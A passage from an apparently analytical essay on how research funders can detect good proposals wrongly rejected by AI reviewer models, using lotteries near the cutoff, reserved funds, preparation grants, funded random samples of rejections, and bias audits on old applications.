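A lottery near the cutoff helps good work that carries a small shared penalty. In the earlier example of two equally good proposals, the novel one scored half a point lower, so a noise-free model never chose it. If the two enter a draw for one grant, the novel proposal wins half the time. But the lottery doesn't help a proposal like D, whose score is far below the cutoff.

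A funder that applies this method to a reviewer model should base the range on the model's errors on past proposals. A range based on repeated runs would often be so narrow that almost no proposals would enter the draw.

### Reserved funds and preparation grants

Reserving funds for risky work addresses a shared bias against it. If reviewers take half a point off every risky proposal, the penalty makes no difference when those proposals compete only with each other. But a penalty that grows with risk would still favour the safest proposals in the fund, and applicants would have a reason to describe ordinary work as risky. The money also has to come from proposals with higher scores. In a survey that Barnett and colleagues cite, 90 percent of Australian researchers agreed that their main medical funder should support risky research that could change its field. That shows demand for such funding,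 but not that reserved funds go to good projects.

Trattner and LaRosa propose limited preparation grants for questions that are worth asking but not yet ready for a full project. Funders would judge these grants by the uncertainty they resolve. For the small language, a grant might pay for a first dataset. Trattner and LaRosa also want universities to support such questions before they reach a funder, because universities under pressure to raise grant income tend to back the applications most likely to win.

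Suppose a full project costs 100 units and has a 20 percent chance of working, while a preparatory study costs 10 units and shows whether it will work. Funding such projects directly costs an average of 500 units per success. Funding the study first, and the full project only if the study shows it will work, costs an average of 150 units per success, with 50 going to five studies and 100 to one full project. Real studies are less conclusive, and reviewing many small grants is expensive. Trattner and LaRosa also support their case with an argument rather than a trial. A funder should not screen applications for preparatory studies with a model trained on full proposals, since it might mark them down for lacking the data the studies are meant to produce.

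### Funding a random sample of rejections

The cleanest way to estimate how many good projects a model rejects is to fund a random sample of the projects it rejects. Suppose a funder receives 10,000 applications, its model removes 2,000, and reviewers choose 1,000 of the rest for grants. The funder also funds 100 of the removed proposals, or 5 percent, chosen at random. When the projects finish, experts who don't know how each one was chosen judge whether it succeeded. If 10 of the 100 succeeded, the best estimate is that 200 of the 2,000 removed projects would have succeeded if funded, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 110 to 350.

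Those 200 are not all mistakes, because the funder could not have paid for everything. The fairest comparison is with the projects that barely won funding. If 15 percent of those succeeded, and only 10 percent of the rejected projects would have, then the model's rejections were right on average.

An average can still hide a bias against one kind of work. If 200 of the 2,000 removed proposals are highly novel, a simple random draw of 100 would include only about ten of them. Three successes in ten would be consistent with any true success rate from about 11 to 60 percent. The funder could instead draw 40 of the 200 novel proposals and 60 of the other 1,800. Twelve successes in 40 would narrow the range to about 18 to 45 percent. To estimate the total number of missed successes, the funder would count each novel success five times and each other success 30 times.

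The cost and the wait depend heavily on the kind of research. The table compares the 2023 screen at "la Caixa" with the invented large funder and an AI research system that rejects 1,000 ideas per round. The assumed values are five years for a grant's results and 65 GPU-hours for an AI experiment, which is the average for the records that Wang and colleagues collected.

| | "la Caixa" | Large funder | AI research system |
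|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections per round | 63 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Random 5 percent | 3 | 100 | 50 |
| Cost per round | About a tenth of its grants | A tenth of its grants | 3,250 GPU-hours |
| Time until 100 results | About 36 years | About 5 years | Under a week with 50 GPUs |

Five years is optimistic for grants. In the data from Barnett and colleagues, papers appeared up to eight years after review, and citations take longer still. The funder would probably have replaced its model by then, but the results would remain useful because the funder could run each new model on the original applications and see whether it also rejects the projects that succeeded.

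The cost of funding a random share of rejected applications rises with the number of rejections, not with the budget. If the large funder let its model reject 9,000 of the 10,000 applications, a random 5 percent would be 450 projects, equal to almost half its grants, so it would have to fund a smaller share. Sending a random sample of rejections to full review is cheaper and faster. Within months, the funder would learn which of these proposals reviewers would have kept, but it couldn't detect a bias that the reviewers share with the model.

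### An audit before use

A funder can find some faults without funding extra projects by testing the model on old applications. To check for bias, it can change the applicant's institution, or make the writing more confident or more cautious, and count how many proposals cross the cutoff in each direction. It should also rescore unchanged copies to see how many cross by chance. Suppose that, out of 400 proposals, 40 pass only with a famous university's name and 20 pass only with a little-known one. If the name had no effect, a gap that large would occur about 1 percent of the time.

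Wen and colleagues ran a similar check by adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas, and found their predictor robust to the change. It had learned from experimental results, so a model trained on reviewers' scores might be less robust.

Wen and colleagues also looked for biases they had not thought of. They used a language model to compare the ideas the predictor picked with those it did not, and to list features that might distinguish the two groups. They then checked 289 of these features on the whole test set. On average, the predictor was right 81.3 percent of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature, and 68.5 percent when it did not. For 34 features, the second figure was below 62 percent, which suggests that the predictor relied on them too much. For instance, it tended to pick complex and specialized ideas. A funder could run the same search on its own model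 at little cost.

The test applications should come from a later year than the training data, since a model can do much worse on new work, as PaperScorer did. The funder should also check accuracy on each topic separately, since a model can be accurate overall and still fail in a new field.

A harder test uses proposals that reviewers rejected but that later succeeded with other funding. A model that imitates those reviewers perfectly will reject all of them, even if it scores well on ordinary tests. The test also needs rejected proposals that later failed, because otherwise a model could pass by accepting everything. Suppose the funder finds 50 of each. A model that accepts 30 of the successes and 15 of the failures has detected a difference that the reviewers missed, while a model that accepts 30 of each is only more lenient than they were.

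These cases take work to find. Cortes and Lawrence could trace only about half of the rejected NeurIPS papers, and rejected grant proposals are probably harder to follow because many never become projects. The successes a funder can find are also unusual because they won support elsewhere. To keep the model from recognizing the cases, the funder should use the original applications and a model whose training data ends before the results became known.

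Auditing the model on old applications can't show how applicants will write once they know that a model will read their work. The funder therefore needs to repeat the audit on each year's applications for as long as it uses the model.
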